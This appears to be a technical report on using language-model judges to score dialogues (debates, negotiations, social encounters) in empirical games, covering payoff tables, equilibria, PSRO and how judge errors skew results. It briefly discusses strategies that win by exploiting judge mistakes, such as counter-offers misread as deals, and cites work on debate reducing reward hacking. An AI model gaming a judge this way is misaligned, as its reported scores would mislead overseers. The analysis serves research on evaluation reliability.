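# Language-model judges as payoff functions in empirical games over dialogues

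## What an empirical game over dialogues is, and what the judge does in it

An empirical game is a game-theoretic model whose payoffs come from running an interaction many times and averaging the results, rather than from written rules. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for auctions, markets and trading contests, which are easy to simulate but hard to describe in equations. More recently, researchers have applied it to conversations between large language models, such as negotiations, debates and scam calls. They give the models different instructions, collect the transcripts, score each side in every transcript, and compute which instructions a self-interested player would choose. Another language model, called the judge, often does the scoring.

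In a small example, two models debate whether cities should ban private cars. The proposer argues for the ban and the opposer argues against it. Before the debate, each side is told to argue by logic, by authority or by emotion. *States as Strings as Strategies* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2024) used Aristotle's names for these, logos, ethos and pathos, as the moves in its debate games. Each instruction is a strategy, meaning whatever determines how a player conducts its side of the dialogue. With three strategies per side, there are nine pairings. The analyst runs each pairing many times, gets a verdict on every debate, and records the share of debates the proposer won minus the share it lost. These values form a payoff table, and the numbers here are invented.

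| Proposer (rows) against opposer (columns) | Logic | Authority | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Authority | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Emotion | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

An entry of +0.2 means that the proposer won 60% of those debates and lost 40%.

### Solving the table

The table lists only the proposer's payoffs because the opposer's are the same numbers with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game. If the judge instead graded each debater out of ten, two logical debaters might get 8 and 7, and two emotional ones 4 and 5. The grades would no longer add up to a fixed total, so the game would be general-sum. Negotiations are usually general-sum, since a good deal can leave both parties better off.

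No pair of fixed strategies is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. If both argue by logic, the proposer can raise its payoff from 0 to +0.2 by switching to emotion. The opposer should then switch to emotion too, which lowers the proposer's payoff to −0.2. From there the proposer does better by going back to logic, for +0.4, and the opposer does better by following, which returns both to where they started.

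The stable choice is a pair of mixed strategies, in which each side picks its instruction at random with fixed probabilities. If the proposer uses logic half the time and emotion half the time, it averages +0.1 against a logical opposer, +0.1 against an emotional one and +0.3 against one that appeals to authority, so it gets at least +0.1 on average whatever the opposer does. If the opposer uses logic three quarters of the time and emotion one quarter, the proposer averages +0.1 from logic, +0.1 from emotion and −0.1 from authority, so it cannot average more than +0.1. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In this equilibrium, the proposer wins 55% of debates.

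How far some other pair of strategies lies from equilibrium is a matter of regret, the most a player could gain by deviating alone. For player $i$ in a profile $\sigma$ (one strategy per player, mixed or not) it is

$$\text{regret}_i(\sigma)=\max_{s_i'}\,u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's average payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is what the others play. When both sides argue by logic, the proposer's regret is 0.2 and the opposer's is 0. NashConv, as *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper describing a widely used software library of games and solvers, defines it, is the sum of the players' regrets: here 0.2, and zero exactly at an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues report an average NashConv of 0.024 over 328 generated debate games with scores between 0 and 1. So their debaters had little left to gain from any other instruction *on the list*. The figure is silent on instructions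 nobody had listed.

A computer can solve a zero-sum table quickly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and the solution carries the kind of guarantee just computed for the proposer. General-sum tables are harder. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that finding an equilibrium for them is PPAD-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as tables grow. A general-sum table may also have several equilibria that favour different players. In a textbook example, two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky, and the table alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

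### Why dialogue needs an empirical game

A debater can't list its legal moves as a chess program can, because its next move can be any paragraph. Gemp and colleagues considered treating each utterance as a move but decided against it, because a solver would have to search for the best string at every turn and would make no use of the model's existing fluency. They also considered treating the model's weights as the strategy, but weights vary continuously, equilibria need not exist in such a space, and nobody can read a list of weights as a way of arguing. A finite menu of instructions avoids the problems of both approaches. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) also uses the prompt as the strategy, and shows that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the sets of prompts are finite. An equilibrium found this way holds only among the instructions on the menu.

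Even with the menu fixed, no formula gives the payoff of emotion against logic, so someone has to run the debates. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), the standard survey of the method, separates the empirical game, which is the estimated table, from the underlying game, which is the situation the analyst cares about. The two can differ because the simulation is itself a model of something else, because the table covers only some of the possible strategies, and because its entries are averages of noisy samples. All of this was true of simulated auctions long before anyone added a language model.

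### The loop

The analyst chooses the strategies and then generates dialogues for every pairing. Even with fixed instructions, two models produce a different transcript on each run because they sample their words from a probability distribution, and the analyst normally varies the motion as well. Each transcript gets a score, and the average score for a pairing becomes its entry in the table.

The averaging takes more dialogues than one might expect. With 100 debates per pairing, each counting +1 or −1, a typical entry in the invented table carries a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the value of the whole game. Wellman and colleagues give a formula for the number $m$ of runs per pairing that keeps every entry within $\epsilon$ of its long-run average, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

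$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is the range of the payoffs and $K$ the number of entries to estimate. For the debate table ($c=2$, $K=9$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$) that comes to 1,178 debates per pairing, or about 10,600 in all. Bounds of this sort are conservative, and a real study could manage with fewer. With too few, though, the table can have what the survey calls spurious equilibria, which are equilibria of the estimates and not of the underlying game.

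Then the analyst solves the table. The simplest studies stop there, but somebody chose their strategies by hand, and an instruction that nobody thought of might beat the solution. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, address this by repeating a cycle: solve the current table, find a strategy that does well against the solution, add it, and run the missing pairings. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) summarizes the cycle as complete, solve and expand. The "oracle" is the procedure that finds the new strategy. Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning, training each new strategy by trial and error over many games against opponents drawn at random from the current solution.

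Suppose the analyst of the car debate had thought only of logic and authority. In that smaller table both sides argue by logic and the payoff is 0. The search finds that emotion would earn the proposer +0.2, but finds nothing better than logic for the opposer. Once emotion is added for the proposer, the solution is emotion against logic, at +0.2. The opposer's search then finds emotion too, which lowers the proposer's payoff to −0.2. When both sides have emotion, the table is complete and its solution is the mixed equilibrium from before. Measured on the full table, NashConv was 0.2, then 0.4, then 0, so the second solution was worse than the first. The numbers in this example are invented, but Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy game in which regret also rises, from 3 to 4 to 5, before it drops to zero, and they caution that progress from one round to the next is difficult to guarantee.

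With language models, the search for new strategies can run on text. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models tuned to the survey answers of different countries negotiated over contested moral questions, and each strategy was a written guideline. The number of possible guidelines is nearly infinite, so each side started with a few core ones. In every round, it drafted new candidates and added the one with the highest expected payoff against the other side's current mixture of guidelines. The process ended when no candidate improved on the existing guidelines. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write each new strategy as a computer program, for repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker.

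### Where the judge sits

Rock-paper-scissors, poker and chess need no judge because the rules determine who won, and a short program can apply them. The same is true of many of the games researchers use to test language models. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), ten strategic games each return a winner automatically. One of them, a negotiation game, determines the winner by adding up the value of the deals the players accepted.

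In free conversation, payoffs can't be computed directly from what the players say. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that when a bargainer mentions a price, it may be making a binding offer, floating a hypothetical or citing the market. Unless the players must also make their offers in a fixed format, scoring the dialogue requires human annotators or a language model that reads the transcript, and the paper calls using a language model for this unreliable.

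Some designs give the language model only a small part in the scoring. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 calls between a phone scammer with ten tactics, such as urgency or a show of authority, and a "baiter" with ten of its own, who poses as a victim to waste the scammer's time. The study built a ten-by-ten zero-sum table for each of three models and solved it by linear programming. A language model read every turn, but only to record which personal details the baiter had given away. A fixed formula then gave the scammer points for card details and other personal data, subtracted points for time, and added 15 points for hanging up early or 100 for a complete set of card details. A manual check of a tenth of the calls found the extraction 94% accurate. Anyone can inspect the formula and dispute its weights. One can also object that it counts everything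 extracted so far, so a tactic that scammers use late in a call gets credit for what earlier tactics achieved.

An open debate, such as one about private cars, has no rule that determines the winner, so someone has to score the transcript with a bare verdict, a probability or a grade. If a language model does the scoring, its output is the payoff function of the game that the analyst solves. Gemp and colleagues call a model in this role a "reward model", a term other authors reserve for a model trained to output a numerical score. Each round of PSRO uses the judge's scores both to fill the payoff table and to select the new strategy added to it.

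So there are two payoffs to keep apart. The judged payoff is what the judge reports. The target payoff is what the analyst wants to measure: the value of the deal, the verdict human readers would give, or whether the winning side was correct. Write $J(d)$ and $T(d)$ for the judged and the target payoff of a dialogue $d$. When strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$, the entry in the table tends, as the dialogues pile up, to

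$$\mathbb{E}[J(d)\mid i,j]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[T(d)\mid i,j]+b(i,j),$$

where $b(i,j)$ is the judge's average error on that pairing. Running more debates shrinks the sampling noise and leaves $b(i,j)$ exactly where it was.

The theory of debate as a way of supervising AI defines the debaters' payoffs separately from the correctness of their answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate protocol as a zero-sum game in which a verifier reads all the messages and returns a number between −1 and 1. One debater's payoff is that number, and the other's is its negative. The protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium of the game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly, which has to be proved. An analyst who prompts a language model to pick the winner usually has no such proof.

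This report is about the gap between judged and target payoff, which can matter even when it is small. Suppose a language-model judge produced the invented table, and a panel of human readers given the same transcripts agreed with it on eight of the nine entries. On the ninth, where an emotional proposer faces a logical opposer, the judge gave the proposer 60% of the debates and the panel gave it 40%, so the proposer's payoff changes from +0.2 to −0.2. The proposer appeals to emotion in half its debates in the judge's equilibrium, while both sides always argue by logic in the panel's. The judge's equilibrium has a NashConv of zero on the judge's table and 0.2 on the panel's.

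## Scoring a negotiation: from transcript to payoff

In a negotiation, the target payoff is often easy to define. If Bob gives up a banana he values at 5 and gets two kiwis he values at 3 each, he gains 1. It is harder to tell from the transcript whether the trade took place, because a conversation can end before the other player accepts or rejects the last proposal.

Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the first worked-out system for getting from such a conversation to an equilibrium. Language models write the messages, determine when the conversation is over, and calculate each side's payoff. The team applied the system to scheduling a meeting, trading fruit and debating.

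### Dialogue as a game tree

Game theorists describe games with turns, such as chess or poker, in *extensive form*, which is a tree. Each branch is a player's action or a chance event, such as the deal of a card. Each path from the root is a history of play, and each complete path ends in a payoff for every player. A player can't tell apart two histories that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, so both belong to the same *information state*, and the player has to choose in the same way in both.

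In the dialogue version, a history is the conversation so far plus each side's private information. Each player's action is an instruction to the model, which writes the words. A model produces the same text from the same prompt and random seed, so the system treats the seed as a chance move, like a dealt card.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob trades fruit with Suzy. Bob has one apple and two bananas. His private values are 10 for an apple, 5 for a banana, 3 for a kiwi and 1 for a blueberry. If the solver picks "calm" for Bob's turn, the model receives the conversation, Bob's fruit, his values and an instruction to use a calm tone. It then writes Bob's message to Suzy.

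In the payoff table for the car debate, each player picked one instruction for the whole dialogue. In a tree, a player can pick a new one at every turn, so a bargainer could open calmly and turn assertive only after a refusal. But with four tones, two seeds per message and two messages from each player, the tree has $(4\times 2)^4 = 4{,}096$ endings, and each needs a score. Gemp and colleagues list the expense of model calls among their main limitations. They add that if humans supplied the payoffs instead, researchers would have to choose carefully which endings to label.

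A conversation ends when a model classifies it as finished or when the players reach a fixed limit on replies. Either rule can affect the payoff. If Suzy makes a good offer in the last permitted message, Bob has no turn to accept it, so the correct payoff is the one for no deal. A lower limit produces more transcripts that stop partway through the bargaining, which are awkward to score.

Scoring usually takes several model calls. In the system's software, a payoff consists of a prompt for the judge, a lowest and a highest possible value, and preliminary prompts that reduce the transcript to the relevant facts. The judge uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. For a fruit trade, it has to decide whether the two sides agreed, find the final terms among the earlier offers, list what each side gave and received, and compute the change in value. A judge that got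 each of these four steps right 97% of the time, independently, would get about 89% of payoffs right. A subtraction error may be small, but a mistake about whether the sides agreed wrongly adds a whole trade to the payoff or leaves one out.

For conversations with no money at stake, such as a chat at the office water cooler, Gemp and colleagues suggest asking a model how content one of the speakers is. Analysts can also combine this payoff with others, so that a deal between two friendly parties could count for more than the same deal with one party feeling slighted. Scoring contentment extends the method to many more conversations, but a program can't compute a right answer to check the judge against, as it can for the value of Bob's fruit.

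### What the solvers found

The system can generate hundreds of new games. From a few examples, a language model writes more names, endowments, private values and opening situations, and each combination is a new game. In the scheduling games, players chose from either the days of the week or a set of tones, depending on the game. When they chose a tone, the model decided which day to propose. The fruit traders also chose among tones. The debaters argued about everyday motions, such as the claim that breakfast is the most important meal of the day.

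Gemp and colleagues solved the trees with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm best known from poker. CFR goes through the tree repeatedly. At each information state, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the player's current mixture, and it shifts probability towards the actions with the largest totals. The output is the average strategy over all passes, which approaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

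Trading and scheduling are general-sum games, for which CFR guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known distribution and tells each player which one to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing the mediator. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do other distributions, including some with correlations between the players' choices that independent players couldn't reproduce.

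The paper measures success by NashConv, which averaged 0.024 for debate, and by the gain from using the solver. Every player starts with the instruction "any", which leaves the tone to the model, and the gain is the increase in one player's payoff when that player alone switches to CFR's strategy. Gemp and colleagues conclude that the solver improves on the unguided model in all three domains.

Both measurements use payoffs from the judge that defined the game, so neither can distinguish better bargaining from bargaining that only scores higher. A low NashConv is evidence that the solver found an approximate equilibrium under the judged payoffs. A positive gain is evidence that the judge assigns higher payoffs to a player with the solver's instructions than to one without them. If the judge misclassified some counter-offers as deals, a player could gain by making more counter-offers.

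Some of the results are less circular than this may suggest, because using the same judge throughout didn't guarantee a favourable result. Gemp and colleagues also trained a small neural network to imitate the solver, so that it could choose tones in unsolved games. They ran ten iterations of CFR on each of 200 generated games and recorded the solver's probabilities at every information state, along with a numerical summary of the text. The network learned to predict the probabilities from the summary. They then set up another game on new examples, in which each player chooses either the plain model or one guided by the network to negotiate for it. In the later version of the paper, players at equilibrium chose the guided model about 76% of the time for fruit trading but only about 44% of the time for scheduling. Gemp and colleagues suspect that the text summaries contained plenty of information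 about tone but very little about which day would suit.

The 76% is a probability, not the size of an advantage. If the guided model earned more against both opponents, an exact equilibrium would give it a probability of 100%. A mixture means that the plain model did at least as well against one of them, or that the solver stopped before reaching an equilibrium.

The system can also search for new instructions, using a text version of PSRO that Gemp and colleagues call *prompt-space response oracles*. It starts from a short menu, here "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and prompts a language model for candidates that might do well against the current solution. The simplest approach is to request a batch of candidates and keep the best, or to continue requesting them until one beats the current score. A more directed method shows the model the existing instructions ranked from worst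 to best and prompts it to continue the list with better ones. Another prompts the model for new categories of instruction besides tone. Each method uses the judge's payoffs to choose which candidate joins the menu.

On the starting menu, "submissive" had the highest probability in both scheduling and fruit trading. The search then added "angry", "happy" and "sad" for scheduling. For fruit trading, the later version of the paper reports "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", while the first version reports a move from submissive to assertive, angry and enthusiastic tones.

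Gemp and colleagues tentatively suggest that submissiveness succeeded early because a model trained on human text may respond to "puppy dog eyes", having read many conversations in which one person appeals to another's sense of fairness. That is plausible, but the payoffs are equally consistent with a judging error. Submissive messages tend to contain polite, half-agreeing phrases, which a judge may mistake for acceptance. Choosing between these explanations would require reading the transcripts to check whether submissive players ended up with better fruit.

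They also compared the equilibrium with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks a fair and efficient agreement by maximizing the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. The two solutions roughly agreed for scheduling. For fruit trading, the bargaining solution was "calm", while the equilibrium favoured assertive, angry and enthusiastic tones, so both traders might be better off if they both stayed calm. Self-interest can leave everyone with less in many other games too. A negotiator trained on the equilibrium could therefore learn a different tone from one trained on the bargaining solution.

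### When the judge invents a deal

Gemp and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 scenarios for each of three outcomes: a valid deal, a rejected deal and an incomplete one. They built the scenarios from templates, so they knew beforehand what changed hands and what it was worth, and didn't need a human reader to determine the correct payoff. They ran the scenarios through a small and a large version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and reported the errors separately for each outcome.

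A thousand scenarios are enough to detect fairly small differences, because at an error rate of 10% the standard error is about one percentage point. But templates are tidier than real transcripts. A model told to be angry may surround its acceptance with complaints, and a test with fixed wording can't measure how that affects the judge.

The paper's appendix includes a case where the judge invented a trade of kiwis for blueberries. Bob values a kiwi at 3 and a blueberry at 1, so an imaginary swap of one blueberry for one kiwi would add 2 to his payoff. It would also raise or lower Suzy's payoff, depending on her values. A simple program could catch this mistake because Bob has no blueberries to give, but it couldn't catch an imaginary trade of a banana for two kiwis, which he could well have made.

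In the first version of the paper, Gemp and colleagues noted that the judge sometimes mistook a counter-offer for an agreement. The mistake is understandable, because "I could do two kiwis for a banana" contains everything a deal needs except the other side's consent. It can happen only in some conversations, and a transcript that ends with "Done, see you at the market" leaves little room for it.

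The judge's error depends on how a dialogue ends, which in turn depends partly on the players' strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge credits a player with 2 units of payoff it didn't earn in a fifth of unfinished dialogues. A hard bargainer that leaves 40% of its dialogues unfinished gains an average of $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 0.16$ per dialogue from these errors, while a conciliatory player that leaves 10% unfinished gains 0.04. If their true average payoffs were 1.00 and 1.08, their judged averages would be 1.16 and 1.12, and the hard bargainer would wrongly rank first.

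More generally, let $q_{ij}(o)$ be the share of dialogues between strategies $i$ and $j$ that end in outcome $o$, and let $e(o)$ be the judge's average error on that outcome. The error in the table entry is then

$$b(i,j)=\sum_{o} q_{ij}(o)\,e(o).$$

Recording a phantom deal usually raises a player's judged payoff and missing a real one usually lowers it, so the two errors can partly cancel in this sum. Suppose the same judge also misses a tenth of completed deals, each worth 3, and is always right about rejections. These figures and those below are again invented.

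| How the dialogue ends | Judge's average error | Hard bargainer | Conciliatory bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | +0.4 | 40% of dialogues | 10% of dialogues |
| Completed deal | −0.3 | 40% of dialogues | 80% of dialogues |
| Rejected | 0 | 20% of dialogues | 10% of dialogues |
| **Error in average payoff** | | **+0.04** | **−0.20** |

The two errors in the hard bargainer's total nearly cancel, so the total looks almost correct. The conciliatory bargainer is scored a fifth of a point too low because it closes so many deals, each of which the judge can miss. A single accuracy figure would conceal these errors. The judge is right about 88% of the hard bargainer's dialogues and 90% of the conciliatory bargainer's, so comparing the two would seem safe.

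The formula assumes that the judge errs equally often on all unfinished dialogues, whichever strategies produced them. If the judge misclassifies submissive counter-offers as consent more often than angry ones, $e(o)$ becomes $e_{ij}(o)$, and testing by outcome alone will miss part of the bias. Splitting the errors by both outcome and strategy would fix this but require many more checked dialogues.

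PaLM 2's error rates are too old to apply to a judge built on a 2026 model. Newer models are much better at reading long text and doing arithmetic, so they presumably invent fewer trades. Basta and colleagues found that a language model extracted personal details from scam calls with 94% accuracy. This is encouraging, but recording a card number is easier than deciding whether two people have agreed. The figure is also pooled, so it doesn't show whether the errors were spread evenly across the tactics. The PaLM 2 test is still useful for its design, which anyone could repeat on a current judge.

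Gemp and colleagues describe writing payoff prompts as finicky work and warn that models used as automatic raters are often not fully reliable. Their software also assumed that all players have the same available actions and the same payoffs, which is a poor fit for negotiations in which a buyer and a seller want different things.

### Computing the payoff from the deal

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by requiring the players to state their agreement in a form that a program can check. The players can still talk freely, but their payoffs depend only on the final division and the values the analyst assigned at the start.

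In 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, analysed negotiations in which two parties divide a set of items that each values differently. The outcome of such a negotiation can be scored from the agreed division and the parties' values, without interpreting any sentences, as a small invented example shows. Ann and Ben divide one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 2 and each ball at 1. Ben values the book at 1, each hat at 1 and each ball at 3. They agree that Ann takes the book and one hat, and that Ben takes the rest. Ann's payoff is 6 and Ben's is 10, so their joint welfare is 16. Ben's share would be worth 5 to Ann, and Ann's share would be worth 2 to Ben. Neither prefers the other's share, so the division is *envy-free*.

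Smithline and colleagues used whole models as strategies, rather than tones. They call these meta-strategies because each model generates its own approach to negotiating from a description of the bargaining problem. The players were nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents that followed simple fixed rules. The researchers estimated a payoff table over these players, found its equilibria, and measured regret, welfare and envy-freeness at those equilibria. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Including more strategic advice in the prompts reduced blatant mistakes.

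Tough, a rule-based player that negotiated rigidly, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This finding would have been hard to trust if the judge had mistaken counter-offers for agreements. A player that refuses to compromise may well end many negotiations without a deal, and such a judge could have given it points for deals that never happened. But the payoffs came from the actual divisions, so Tough scored only for items it received.

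The study used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in its estimates. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the recorded games with replacement and recalculates the results each time. If the equilibrium or a player's regret changes a lot between resamples, the original result was based on too few games. A bootstrap measures sampling noise, which is the main source of error in the payoffs once a formula has replaced the judge. If a judge had scored the games, every resample would contain the same biased scores, so the bootstrap could give narrow error bars around the wrong answer.

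*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, also treats the choice of a model as a game. Two users, Alice and Bob, each pick a language model to represent them, aiming to maximize their own expected payoff. They know the type of game but not its exact parameters. In bargaining, the solution was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Alice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Bob. A model that does well in one role can do badly in the other. Human players' results in the bargaining games also depended on the role. They earned much less than the models as Bob and significantly more as Alice, although both roles have the same information. An analyst who assumed that both players face the same payoffs, as the fruit-trading software did, would average out these differences.

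The closest counterpart to fruit trading is a game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Players receive coloured chips, value each colour privately, and negotiate trades to increase the value of their chips. The study gave identical random endowments to 216 human participants, to language models and to specialized agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A chip in a given seat is worth the same whether a person or a model plays that seat, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge, such as a language model that might find other language models' messages easier to follow.

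The chip study also cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) about bargaining when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. In that situation, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can give both sides an incentive to be honest and still complete every worthwhile trade. Some worthwhile trades will therefore fail even between perfectly rational bargainers. An analyst will regularly have to score rejected and incomplete negotiations, so the judge needs to be reliable on those as well as on completed deals.

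Computed payoffs also have drawbacks. The players must follow a format, so a model that agrees to a good deal in conversation but records it wrongly may get nothing. That result is appropriate if the analyst wants to know how the model would perform with a real ordering system, but misleading if the analyst is interested in persuasion. A larger drawback is that a formula covers only what its designer thought to include. If it counts only price, a seller who gets the best price by insulting the buyer receives the same payoff as one who gets it politely.

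### Rating what no formula covers

In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to score those other aspects of a conversation. In their simulated social encounters, two players receive characters, a shared situation and private goals. In one encounter, a seller offers an antique chair for \$100 but privately aims to get \$90, while an interested buyer privately aims to pay \$80. The players can talk, gesture, take physical actions or walk out, and an encounter lasts at most 20 turns. The study combined 90 scenarios with pairs drawn from 40 characters to make 450 tasks.

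After each encounter, a rater scores each player on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10. Relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5, because a player can damage a friendship or lose money. Keeping secrets and obeying social rules run from −10 to 0, because Zhou and colleagues treat both as a baseline that a player can fail to meet but not exceed.

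To test whether GPT-4 could do the rating, Zhou and colleagues had several crowd workers score each player in 200 encounters on an 11-point scale. GPT-4 received the same instructions and gave scores with reasons. The human raters agreed only moderately, at 0.503 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The target payoff was therefore uncertain, so Zhou and colleagues averaged several raters' scores to make it more reliable.

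GPT-4's scores were closest to the human averages on goal completion, finances and relationships, and much further off on other dimensions. For encounters between models, the correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.22 for secrets and 0.33 for both new knowledge and social rules. When humans played the characters, the correlation for new knowledge was 0.19. A correlation of 0.33 means one set of scores accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. Some of these correlations may be low even though GPT-4 and the human raters mostly agree. If hardly anyone gives away a secret, nearly all the scores are zero, and a few disagreements are enough to lower the correlation sharply.

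Some scoring errors affect neither the correlation with human ratings nor the equilibria. If GPT-4 gave every player one point too many, or multiplied every score by 1.5, the correlation would stay the same. So would the equilibria, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, preserves every comparison between that player's strategies. But the correlation over all encounters can also be high when GPT-4 consistently overrates one strategy, provided that strategy accounts for few of the encounters. An equilibrium solver may then give that strategy most of the probability.

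A player has to act on one overall payoff, so the dimensions must be combined. If the analyst adds the seven scores, their ranges act as weights that nobody deliberately chose. Errors in a single score can also change which action is best. In an invented example, a seller who lies about the chair's age gains 3 points for goal completion but loses 2 for the relationship and 2 for breaking a social rule, so honesty is better by one point. If the judge doesn't penalize the broken rule, lying is better by one point. An error on one dimension where the judge is known to be weak is enough to reverse the ranking, and its good agreement on goals and finances doesn't prevent this. The same problem arises when agents are trained on such ratings, which some researchers have since done.

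Some games between language models still use judged satisfaction. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, studied a coordinator that must guess the hidden preferences of the models it directs. In one experiment, the coordinator assigned contributions to a shared pot to three players, each with one of four hidden attitudes to cooperation. The payoff was each player's satisfaction, which the same language model that played the role judged after being prompted with that player's attitude. A separate version of the experiment replaced these scores with a formula.

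Scoring the game both with and without a judge is a good precaution, because a method that works only with the judged scores would deserve suspicion. This is possible because a contribution to a pot is a number. Shi and colleagues also tried open-ended dialogue, where their method updated its beliefs about the players but the score didn't improve. Perhaps better guesses about the players' preferences don't help much in conversation, or perhaps the scoring is too coarse to show the benefit.

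## Scoring a debate: verdicts, win probabilities and what counts as an error

A debate's payoff depends entirely on how the analyst asks the judge for an opinion and turns the answer into a number, because a debate doesn't end in a deal whose value can be calculated. These choices affect how many debates are needed to estimate the payoff table, and they can change which strategies are in equilibrium.

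### Verdicts, votes and probabilities

The format that takes the least compute is a single verdict. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, who gets 1 while the loser gets 0 (or +1 and −1, as in the car debate). This takes one call to any model, and the two payoffs always add up to the same total. It is also the noisiest format, because a debate the judge found nearly even is scored the same as a one-sided one.

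Sampling several verdicts helps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on another model's verdicts. One debater, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, the other, Bob, criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. This game is constant-sum, and subtracting a half from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing the equilibria. The full rewards were not quite constant-sum, because Kenton and colleagues also penalised critiques that ran over a word limit and didn't give the lost points to the opponent.

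How much the extra votes help depends on where the noise comes from. Let $p_d$ be the probability that the judge picks the proposer on reading transcript $d$. With $k$ independent votes per transcript, the proposer's share of the votes has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_d)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_d(1-p_d)]}{k}.$$

The first term is the variation between debates, which rejudging does not reduce. Suppose $p_d$ is 0.9 for half the transcripts of a pairing and 0.3 for the rest, and payoffs are +1 and −1. Then 100 debates with one vote each again give a standard error of about 0.10. Eight votes per debate reduce it to 0.07, and unlimited votes to 0.06. The first few extra votes are worth buying, since a judge call usually costs less than the several calls that produced the debate, but beyond eight votes the money is better spent on new debates.

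The votes have to be random samples. At temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the same judge would pick the proposer on every 0.9 transcript and on no 0.3 transcript. The proposer's average payoff would then be 50% instead of 60%. Taking the majority of many votes on each transcript has the same effect.

An analyst can also get $p_d$ from a single call, if the provider reveals the probabilities behind each word. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this to study their judge's confidence. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to answer with only the letter A or B, then rescaled the two letters' probabilities to add up to 1. This makes the payoffs constant-sum and free of voting noise. But a judge confined to one letter can't reason first, and if it is allowed to, the letter's probability mostly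 reflects the conclusion it has just written and is usually close to 0 or 1.

Adding up log probabilities is riskier than adding up probabilities, because one nearly certain verdict can outweigh several others. In Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, two debating prompts met four times, so that each argued both answers and spoke both first and second. The prompt with the higher total log probability won the match. If a judge gave one prompt winning probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, that prompt would average 0.675 but lose the match, with a log total of −7.2 against its opponent's −6.9. Near-certainty in language-model judges is often unreliable, so it doesn't justify this much weight.

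### When each side has its own score

A judge can also grade the debaters separately. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2025) had GPT-4 score both sides and then announce a winner in a single call. A grade out of ten gives more information than a verdict alone, but judges use the scale differently. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model and human scores for debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but strong judges tended to give lower scores, which is harmless if they lower every score equally.

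A rubric total adds up marks for several qualities, such as clarity, evidence and rebuttal. It requires a longer answer from the judge, or one call per quality. Adding qualities makes the total more stable only if the errors in their marks are independent, but a fluent speech may raise the judge's marks on all of them.

The two debaters' grades don't have to add up to a fixed sum, and neither do their rubric totals. In this invented game, each debater argues either carefully or aggressively, and each cell lists the proposer's grade first and the opposer's second.

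| Proposer (rows) against opposer (columns) | Careful | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8, 8 | 4, 7 |
| Aggressive | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

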